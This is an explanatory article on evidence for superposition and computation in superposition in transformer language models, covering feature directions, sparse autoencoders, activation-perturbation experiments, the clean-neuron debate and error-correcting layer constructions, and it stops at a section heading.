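# Evidence for Computation in Superposition in Transformer Activations

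## Features, superposition and perturbing activations

Computation in superposition is a hypothesis about how neural networks, particularly large language models, compute many properties of their input with relatively few neurons. A network is in superposition when it represents more properties of its input than its internal vectors have dimensions. It computes in superposition when one of its layers also computes more new properties than the layer has neurons. Both ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a trained network's algorithms from its weights and internal states. If language models do compute this way, their neurons will rarely correspond one to one with anything a person could name.

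The hypothesis is hard to check directly because nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents, but it can be tested indirectly. In theory, values that share dimensions interfere with one another, so a network that computes with them over many layers needs some way to remove the interference. The same mechanism should also remove most of any small artificial change to the network's activations. Since 2024, researchers have looked for this effect by altering language models' activations and measuring how later layers change.

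### The residual stream and the MLP layers

The models studied here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, an old, small OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often. In the experiments below, an "activation" is the value of this vector at one layer and one position.

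Attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. MLP layers consist of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies the result by a fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe this vector as a steering vector that the context switches on. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

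A layer needs its nonlinear function to compute anything new. For example, if two properties x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, a neuron that calculates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. It therefore computes "x₁ and x₂", which no weighted sum can do without ReLU's bend at zero.

The individual entries of the residual stream are not special. Each layer reads and writes through a matrix, so rotating the whole stream and every matrix to match would change what each entry holds but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Anyone looking for meaning in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions, and the architecture doesn't show which ones are meaningful.

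### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses in later computation, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Most of the research on superposition assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is on this input, with zero meaning it is absent. For a French sentence about a dog, the French and dog directions have positive weights in the sum, and the "this is Python code" direction has weight zero.

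The assumption that concepts are directions could be wrong. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say it is not trivial in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the subject its present form. In support, they point to older findings on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The weak version of the assumption is that some concepts are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version in some models. The claim that particular features are in superposition needs only the weak version.

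One reads a feature off an activation by taking the activation's dot product with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If all the feature directions were perpendicular, each reading would equal fᵢ exactly. But a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap.

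Superposition is this arrangement: more features than dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. "Nearly" buys an enormous amount of room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. The price is interference. With directions of length 1, the reading of feature i comes out as

fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ times the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ)

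and everything after the plus sign is false. One active feature makes others look slightly active.

Superposition causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and so point in opposite directions along one line. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. The scheme fails only when both are active at once, because they cancel and both look absent. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently, that happens on one input in ten thousand. If each is active half the time, it happens on a quarter of all inputs, which is too often to justify storing one number instead of two.

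### Interference in 768 dimensions

The same arithmetic works for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The overlap between two random directions of length 1 averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. So if one feature is active with value 1, a typical inactive feature reads as about 0.036 or −0.036 instead of 0, which is harmless.

If 20 other features are active, each with value 1, each adds a false reading of about 0.036, some positive and some negative. These partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of active features and comes to √(20/768), or 0.16. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for random directions whose lengths vary slightly around 1. By its formula, an inactive feature reads 0 give or take 0.16, and an active one reads 1 give or take 0.17.

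For a single feature that is still comfortable. A cut at 0.5 separates present from absent about 999 times in 1,000. The difficulty is that a model in superposition has a great many inactive features, and each of them gets its own chance of a large false reading. Suppose the model represents 10,000 features:

| Other features active | Typical false reading | Inactive features, out of 10,000, that read above 0.5 |
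|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | none |
| 20 | 0.16 | about 10 |
| 50 | 0.26 | about 250 |
| 200 | 0.51 | about 1,600 |

With 20 features truly active, then, roughly ten more look active and are not. With 200, the false positives swamp the real ones.

The feature directions in trained models are not random, but they seem to overlap about as much as random ones would. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports typical overlaps of order √(1/m) in m dimensions for the features that a model represents strongly. The assumption that interference acts as plain noise is more doubtful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that it holds for features that are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features tend to occur together, a model can arrange their directions so that the overlap makes each feature's reading more accurate. For example, if texts that mention Paris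 usually also concern France, a little leakage from one feature to the other is mostly correct. The figures in the table are best read as applying when the model gets no such help.

### Storing and computing

Everything so far concerns storage. A network can store 100 sparse values in 50 numbers by giving each value a direction in a 50-dimensional space, multiplying each direction by its value and adding up the resulting vectors. The neurons don't have to compute anything with the values, which only need to be recoverable from the sum.

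Computing with features in superposition requires more than representing them. A layer computes in superposition when it evaluates more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with 50 neurons has to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse values. If each neuron handled only one value, the layer would ignore the other 50. To compute all 100, it has to use each neuron for several functions and read each output from a combination of neurons, arranged so that functions sharing a neuron seldom interfere with one another. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguished computing in superposition from representing features in it because earlier theory had mostly studied superposition as a way to fit information through a bottleneck, with little or no computation in the compressed form.

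Evidence that a model stores features in superposition is not yet evidence that it computes with them that way, because it could do one without the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that well-trained transformers have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

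### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose the features in a toy model but have to find them in a language model, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate, small network trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the language model. It has a dictionary of directions, many more than the activation has dimensions. Given an activation, it calculates a coefficient for each direction, most of them zero, and approximates the activation by adding up the directions multiplied by their coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or caps the number of nonzero coefficients. Researchers hope that, if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, learning those directions is the best way to rebuild them accurately from few directions.

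The entries of the dictionary are called latents, and a latent is not necessarily a feature. The SAE learns a latent to reconstruct data, but the language model may not use the same direction for anything. The number of latents also does not measure the number of features, since the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary beforehand. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live. They also repeat a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

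### Perturbing an activation

SAEs look for structure in the activations themselves. A perturbation experiment looks at how the rest of the model responds when an activation changes. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) ran an early version on GPT-2 small at the research organisation Apollo Research, and most later work follows the same steps:

1. Run the model on a short piece of text and record the activation at an early layer. Heimersheim and Mendel took 10-token passages of web text and used the residual stream just before the second block of layers, at the last token.
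2. Choose a direction and a size, and calculate a changed version of the activation.
3. Run the model on the same text again, but overwrite the activation at that layer and position with the changed version. This overwriting is activation patching.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, then compare a late activation, or the model's output, with its value in the original run.
5. Repeat with larger and larger changes. The result is a curve of downstream response against the size of the perturbation, one for each text and direction.

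Perturbing the last token keeps the experiment simple because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the change cannot spread to other tokens. Perturbing at an early layer leaves many layers in which the model can respond. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturb at layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer. They avoid the last layer because the residual stream behaves atypically there.

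Researchers mostly measure the response in one of two ways. One is the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the late activations in the original and perturbed runs. It includes every difference, even those that never affect the output. It also has no natural scale. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments, it varies a good deal between texts, so comparisons between directions are most meaningful on the same text.

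The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares outputs instead. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. If P is a token's original probability and Q is its probability after the perturbation, the KL divergence is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the perturbed model assigns low probability to tokens that the original model rated as likely. Heimersheim and Mendel sometimes used 0.5 as the threshold for a substantial effect. For example, if the original model gave one token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.5 with natural logarithms means that this probability has dropped to about 0.61.

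There are also two ways to make the change. An additive perturbation replaces the activation a with a + s·d, where d is a direction of length 1 and s is the size of the perturbation. This usually lengthens the activation as well as turning it. For example, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41 per cent. A later effect could therefore come from the turn or from the added length.

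A norm-preserving perturbation removes the ambiguity by rotating the activation toward the direction while holding its length (its norm) fixed:

a(θ) = cos(θ)·a + sin(θ)·‖a‖·u

Here θ is the angle of rotation, ‖a‖ is the length of the activation, and u is the part of d perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the activation by about half its own length. Rotation also multiplies the original activation by cos(θ), so every active feature loses 13 per cent of its strength at 30 degrees and half at 60 degrees. An additive perturbation leaves the existing features at full strength, apart from interference.

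The choice of direction matters more than either of these details. In the 768-dimensional example, adding a vector of length 4.5 in a random direction shifts the reading of every feature by about 0.16, as much as 20 extra active features would. Adding it along a feature direction raises that feature's reading by 4.5 and shifts the others by about 0.16. For the later layers, the random vector adds a little interference to each of thousands of features, while the vector along a feature direction effectively switches one feature on at more than four times its normal strength.

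## Whether language models represent features in superposition

### The toy model of 2022

Researchers first produced superposition on demand in networks far too small to process language. Elhage and colleagues wanted a case in which nobody could dispute what the features were, so they made the features up. Each input was a list of n numbers. Each number was zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

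h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b holds one bias per feature, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training minimised the squared error, with more important features weighted more heavily.

When five features in two dimensions were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs, like the two features that share a single number in the example above. When they were sparse enough, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions followed the same pattern. A version without the ReLU represented only the m most important features, however sparse they were.

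The pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose each direction has length 1.2, which multiplies every overlap by 1.44, and every bias is −0.45. If one feature is active with value 1, its output is 1.44 − 0.45, or about 1. Its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the two far features get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is essentially perfect. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with value 1, each gets only 0.28 before the bias, so both outputs are zero, while the inactive feature between them has an output of about 0.45. Sparsity keeps such errors rare, as it does with two features in one number.

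These experiments established that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy network's only task was to store and rebuild a list, and the researchers chose how sparse the list was.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* later used almost the same toy model but also varied weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks the weights. With strong weight decay, a network with 1,000 features and m dimensions represented roughly the m most frequent features. With the decay reversed, so that short directions grew, the network represented nearly all 1,000, on data with the same statistics. Sparse features are therefore not enough to show whether language models represent features in superposition, and the evidence has to come from trained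 language models.

### Word pairs in Pythia

Multi-token phrases are a natural place to look for superposition. "Social security" is two tokens, and the pair means something quite different from either word alone. A model has to recognise a great many such phrases, probably more than an early layer has neurons. They also suit superposition unusually well, because only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, so two of them are never active together.

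Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for two-word phrases such as "social security" in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models. These are open models from EleutherAI, and the seven ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The search used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some property, and a sparse probe may use only a few neurons. For each of 21 compound words, the probe had to distinguish the full pair from pairs that shared only one of its words. For "social security", these would include "social media" and "national security".

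Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a corpus of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those passages would have concluded that it detects German words.

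No single neuron reliably picked out a compound word, but a small set could. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other inputs, but few of those inputs activate all three, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

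The models' weights also supported this conclusion. A neuron that has to filter out interference should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that a partial match doesn't activate it. The researchers multiplied the size of the input weights by the bias for every neuron in all seven models, and the early layers stood out. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers probably use much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that each seemed to respond to a single feature, such as French text. Switching off a single French neuron raised the smallest model's loss (its average prediction error) by 8 per cent on French text and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2 per cent.

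The "social security" result is good evidence that several neurons jointly carry information that none of them carries alone, but weaker evidence that the layer holds more features than it has neurons. Suppose one feature writes 1 to each of two neurons, and another writes 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Both neurons respond to both features, so each appears to mix them, yet there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are perpendicular.

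Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a set of neurons can detect a property better than any single neuron without superposition, because the property may be a combination of simpler ones. For example, three neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would together identify living female soccer players. This explanation is less natural when the neurons respond to unrelated triggers like "prime factors" and "International Coven", but whether the triggers are unrelated is a human judgement. The researchers also summed the outputs of the three "social security" neurons themselves. Their result shows that a later layer could read "social security" from these neurons, but not whether one does.

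### Token vectors in open models

Token vectors avoid part of this problem because a model certainly uses them. At its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a larger product makes that token more probable. GPT-2 small has 50,257 such vectors in 768 dimensions, and anyone can read them directly from the weights.

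*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats each token as a feature and examines the token vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of nonzero length, so none of the models saved space by shrinking the vectors of rare tokens to zero, as the toy networks did with unimportant features. The average squared overlap between vectors was roughly 1/m in m dimensions, although the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

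That figure is close to the minimum that geometry allows. For N vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be less than

(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

which is 0.00128 for GPT-2 small. Random directions would average 1/768, or 0.00130. So the measurement is what one would expect if the vectors made good use of the space, but it can't tell a careful arrangement from a haphazard one.

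The paper also tests whether the part of the loss that depends on model size falls in proportion to 1/m, as it should if interference between token vectors causes much of a model's error. The researchers fitted a power law to the losses of all four families and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. The agreement is encouraging, but the paper cites another theory that makes the same prediction. In that theory, many parts of a model do the same job with independent noise, and a wider model averages more of the noise away. Wider models are usually deeper too, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate.

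It is also unclear whether tokens are features in the required sense. With 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions, overlap is unavoidable. All 50,257 dot products are weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, and the token vectors would overlap even if the model used those numbers for 768 broad factors, such as topic and part of speech. The case is clearer on the input side, where GPT-2 uses the same vectors to write each token into the residual stream. Each position holds exactly one token, and later layers depend on which one it is. This is superposition by the definition used here, but about the easiest kind possible, because two tokens never occupy the same position and so never interfere. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can keep dozens of unrelated features active in one vector.

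### Why SAE latents are indirect evidence

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn more nameable latents than the activations have dimensions even when nothing is in superposition. So although SAEs trained on language models have far more latents than the activations have dimensions, and people can name many of them, this doesn't by itself show that the models represent features in superposition.

Suppose a model represents an object's colour and shape in an eight-dimensional space, with a perpendicular direction for each of four colours and four shapes, so nothing is in superposition. An SAE with eight latents can reconstruct any object from two active latents, one for its colour and one for its shape. An SAE with 16 latents can do it with one active latent, by learning a separate latent for each combination, such as "red triangle". Training favours the second solution because it is sparser.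 The SAE then has twice as many latents as the space has dimensions, and every latent has an obvious meaning, but the model still has only eight features.

Structure in the text can also produce interpretable latents, and SAEs can score well on the usual measures even when the network's weights are random. A good SAE therefore shows only that the activations have a sparse description. Showing that the model uses that description requires examining what later layers do with it.

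Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAEs do. Without first training a dictionary, they used the neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output. This weakens one reason for the popularity of SAEs, the belief that neurons are too tangled to study.

### The case for clean neurons

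In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature wherever it had room, so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no published second circuit with the right shape. The evidence from the "social security" neurons has the same gap.

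Cammarata attributes the uninterpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to poor learning rather than superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car. If superposition were at work, one would expect their neurons to mix more unrelated things.

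Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls them a broad pointer rather than a precise score.

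Whether a neuron's triggers are unrelated depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata thinks that most neurons with apparently unrelated triggers acquired them step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training might well think its triggers were arbitrary. However, an inventive reader can find a connection between almost any two things. Tracking a neuron during training guards against this better than explaining it afterwards, but the 90 per cent figure still needs an independent check.

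In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons less by what makes them fire than by what they add to the residual stream. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when it fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it would seem to have two unrelated functions. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

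This result is more directly relevant to superposition than a count of triggers. A neuron always writes the same vector, so if it served several unrelated functions, it would contribute to all of them whenever it fired for any one, and other neurons would have to cancel the excess. Vectors that mix unrelated functions in this way appear to be rare, at least among contributions strong enough to identify. A neuron that contributed very slightly to hundreds of functions would be harder to detect.

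*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how much weak activations matter by removing them from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

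Goodfire's 92.2 per cent is less impressive as a statement about language models in general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, whose models have no separate experts, the share fell with size, from 37.9 per cent (about 14,000 neurons) in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent (about 286,000) in the largest. Even in the model that Goodfire tested, counting the expert that processes every token raises the share from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. These results show that a large model uses far more of its neurons at once than the Goodfire figure suggests. They don't show that each neuron has several jobs, since a model could need 286,000 neurons with one job apiece. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent.

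### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

All of this work on clean neurons concerns the MLP layers, which are much wider than the residual stream. If only a third of the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small each computed a separate feature for later layers to use, the residual stream would have to represent 1,024 features in 768 dimensions. Clean neurons are therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and they require it if they compute enough different features.

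It is harder to say how varied the jobs are, because there are far fewer separate features than neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token across 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each neuron added an unrelated feature of equal strength, the typical false reading after a single layer would be √(4,600/5,376), or about 0.93, nearly as large as a true reading. No later layer could tell the two apart, so many of the neurons must be adding to the same features or adding very little. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that they add to the same features. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact.

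Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream, arguing that the need for compression is much greater there. Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separately active parts. VPD finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas a layer that computed in superposition should have more.

The new results are stronger evidence against the idea that neurons are shared between computations. A layer in which nearly every neuron has one job is not computing in superposition. Cammarata's figures still allow a little sharing, because they count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. If the two have different jobs, the neuron computes two functions, which cannot interfere since an activation is never positive and negative at once. But this at most doubles a layer's capacity, while the theory of computation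 in superposition allows for far more.

The results from Pythia are still evidence that some layers represent features in superposition. They come from the early layers of small models, which have to recognise a huge number of phrases with few neurons and so would benefit most from sharing neurons between features. An audit that averages over all the layers of a 32-billion-parameter model could easily miss this sharing.

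Even a neuron that performs a single function has to read its input from the residual stream. If the stream represents features in superposition, that input contains interference, and the neuron has to respond to the right features without responding to the interference.

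## Why computing in superposition requires error correction

Filtering out interference is fairly easy for one layer and much harder for many layers in a row. To study this, Hänni and colleagues designed networks by hand and proved what they compute. Half the layers in their deep networks only remove errors. A much smaller handmade network illustrates the main ideas.

### Eight athletes on six neurons

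Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether they belong to one of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning or Michael Jordan. Each of the 16 names is an input that equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. The obvious design uses eight neurons, one per athlete, each computing ReLU(first name + last name − 1).

Six are enough if the neurons share the work. Each neuron serves four athletes. It adds up their eight names and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 when it receives both a first and a last name from its group, and 0 when it receives only one. Each athlete has three neurons, and no two athletes have the same three. Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Jordan has 4, 5 and 6. The network adds up the six outputs, subtracts 2.5, and answers "famous" if the score is positive:

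| Input | Neurons that output 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

Peyton Ruth is not one of the athletes, but the name activates both neurons that Manning and Ruth share. The threshold of 2.5 removes this interference, because a real athlete always activates three neurons and a mismatched pair of names activates at most two.

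The six neurons also distinguish the athletes. The average of neurons 1, 3 and 5 is 1 for Peyton Manning and at most 2/3 for any other pair of names, so a later layer can read eight different ANDs from six neurons. This is a small case of computation in superposition. The saving grows quickly, since the same design needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes. But the design depends on sparsity. If Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan appear together, all six neurons output 1, and all eight athletes seem to be present.

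### The AND of every pair

Hänni and colleagues generalise this to a task they call the universal AND. The input is m yes-or-no features, of which at most s are active at once, and the layer must compute the AND of every pair. For 1,000 features that is 499,500 ANDs, and the obvious design needs one neuron per AND.

They count a feature as computed if a linear readout gives its value to within a small error ε on every input:

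|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

Here a(x) is the vector of neuron outputs on input x, fₖ(x) is the true value of feature k (0 or 1), and rₖ is a fixed readout vector for that feature. If ε is 0.1, the readout is always between −0.1 and 0.1 when the feature is absent and between 0.9 and 1.1 when it is present. This is stricter than requiring only that some cutoff separate present from absent, because a cutoff can exist even when the two groups of readings almost touch, and a little more interference would then make them overlap.

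In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so its output is nonzero only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the outputs of all neurons that read both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, and let each neuron read each feature with probability 0.05. Any two features then share about 25 neurons. Suppose five features are active. The average reading for the AND of A and B depends on which five:

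- If A and B are both active, every shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the three other active features add about 0.05 each. The reading is about 1.15 instead of 1.
- If only A is active, a shared neuron outputs something only if it also reads one of the four other active features. The reading is about 0.20 instead of 0.
- If neither is active, a shared neuron has to read at least two of the five active features. That is rare, and the reading is about 0.02.

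So 10,000 neurons can provide 499,500 ANDs with moderate errors. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and a proof has to cover even the pair with the largest error, so the theorem uses a higher probability, log²m/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Two features then share about log⁴m neurons, and only a fraction log²m/√d of those also read any given third feature. For a fixed number of active features, the error is at most of order log⁴m/√d, so an error below ε requires a width of order log⁸m/ε². Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies this width by 256, while the number of pairs grows a millionfold.

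### When the inputs share dimensions too

That result, Theorem 1 in the paper, assumes that every input feature has its own entry. Features in superposition in a residual stream do not, so the layer has to read them through interference. The paper gives two different widths for this case, Õ(m^(2/3)) in the abstract and Õ(√m) in Theorem 2, where the tilde means "ignoring logarithmic factors". For a million features, these come to about 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

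The larger figure is the one that the construction supports. If the input vector also has d dimensions and few features are active, each reading has an error of about 1/√d. A neuron reads about m/√d features, again ignoring logarithms. Their errors have random signs, so they add up to about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). At a width of √m it would grow with the number of features, and neurons would fire at random. The very small widths of Theorem 1 therefore hold only for inputs that are not in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also attribute the m^(2/3) figure to Hänni and colleagues when they compare the two papers.

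### How errors grow with depth

In a deep network, each layer passes its ANDs to the next, along with any errors in them. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many of these inexact values, so that layer's outputs have even larger errors. Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers if nothing reduces it.

The figures below are made up for illustration. Suppose an absent feature starts with a false reading of 0.04, and each layer doubles the error it receives and adds 0.04 of its own. A second version of the network applies a threshold function after every layer, which turns readings below 1/3 into 0 and readings above 2/3 into 1, and rises linearly between them. Writing the cleaned features back into a shared vector brings back a false reading of 0.04.

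| Layer | Error without correction | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Without correction, the value of an absent feature rises to 0.60 by layer 3, which is closer to 1 (present) than to 0 (absent). Correction prevents this buildup, but it has to start before the error reaches 0.5, because the threshold moves values below 0.5 toward 0 and values above 0.5 toward 1. If the threshold were first applied after layer 3, it would raise the error from 0.60 to 0.80.

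The threshold function has to be nonlinear because no linear step could remove enough of the interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the minimum overlap given earlier for token vectors also limits how far a linear readout can reduce interference, provided the readout is scaled so that each feature reads 1 when it alone is active. When features far outnumber dimensions, even the best such readout therefore leaves almost as much interference as random directions do.

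A threshold can remove the error completely. Borobia and colleagues stored about a million features along random directions in 1,024 dimensions and applied a threshold of 0.5 to every reading. With up to eight features active, this recovered the exact set of active features in at least 95 per cent of trials. They also state that the method always works if the number of active features times the largest overlap between two directions, plus any other error in the readings, is less than 0.5. The term for other error matters for perturbation experiments because an artificial change to the activation introduces this kind of error.

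### A layer that removes interference

The simplest way to correct errors would be to give every feature a threshold of its own. But that takes at least one neuron per feature, and a network in superposition has too few neurons. The correction has to happen in superposition too. Lemma 7 of Hänni and colleagues shows that this is possible, and their appendix builds the layer in four steps:

1. Assign each feature a random set of units, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each unit in the set.
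2. Read every feature from the incoming vector. Each reading is its true value, 0 or 1, plus a small error.
3. Let each unit add up the readings of all the features assigned to it, multiplied by their signs. The true values add up to a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The errors have random signs and mostly cancel.
4. Round each unit's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

If the errors in a unit add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them entirely. The rounding function is a staircase with flat steps and steep rises that eight ReLU neurons can build. The sign patterns from the first step become the new feature directions. These directions overlap slightly, so the output has some new interference, but none of the old interference remains.

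The layer can fail when the errors in a unit exceed 1/3, which happens if too many features share the unit or the incoming interference is too large. It can also fail when three or more active features share a unit and push its total beyond 2, which is rare when few features are active. The construction allows at most about d^(3/2) features in d dimensions. At that limit, the incoming interference must already be close to 1/√d, and the layer reduces it only by a logarithmic factor. This reduction is still enough if a correction layer follows every computing layer.

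Theorem 8 combines the two kinds of layer into a network that can emulate any Boolean circuit with m gates per level and L levels, where L may be as large as a power of m. The network has 2L layers, each about m^(2/3)·s² neurons wide, and emulates the circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most s features active at every level.

### How many features a network can compute

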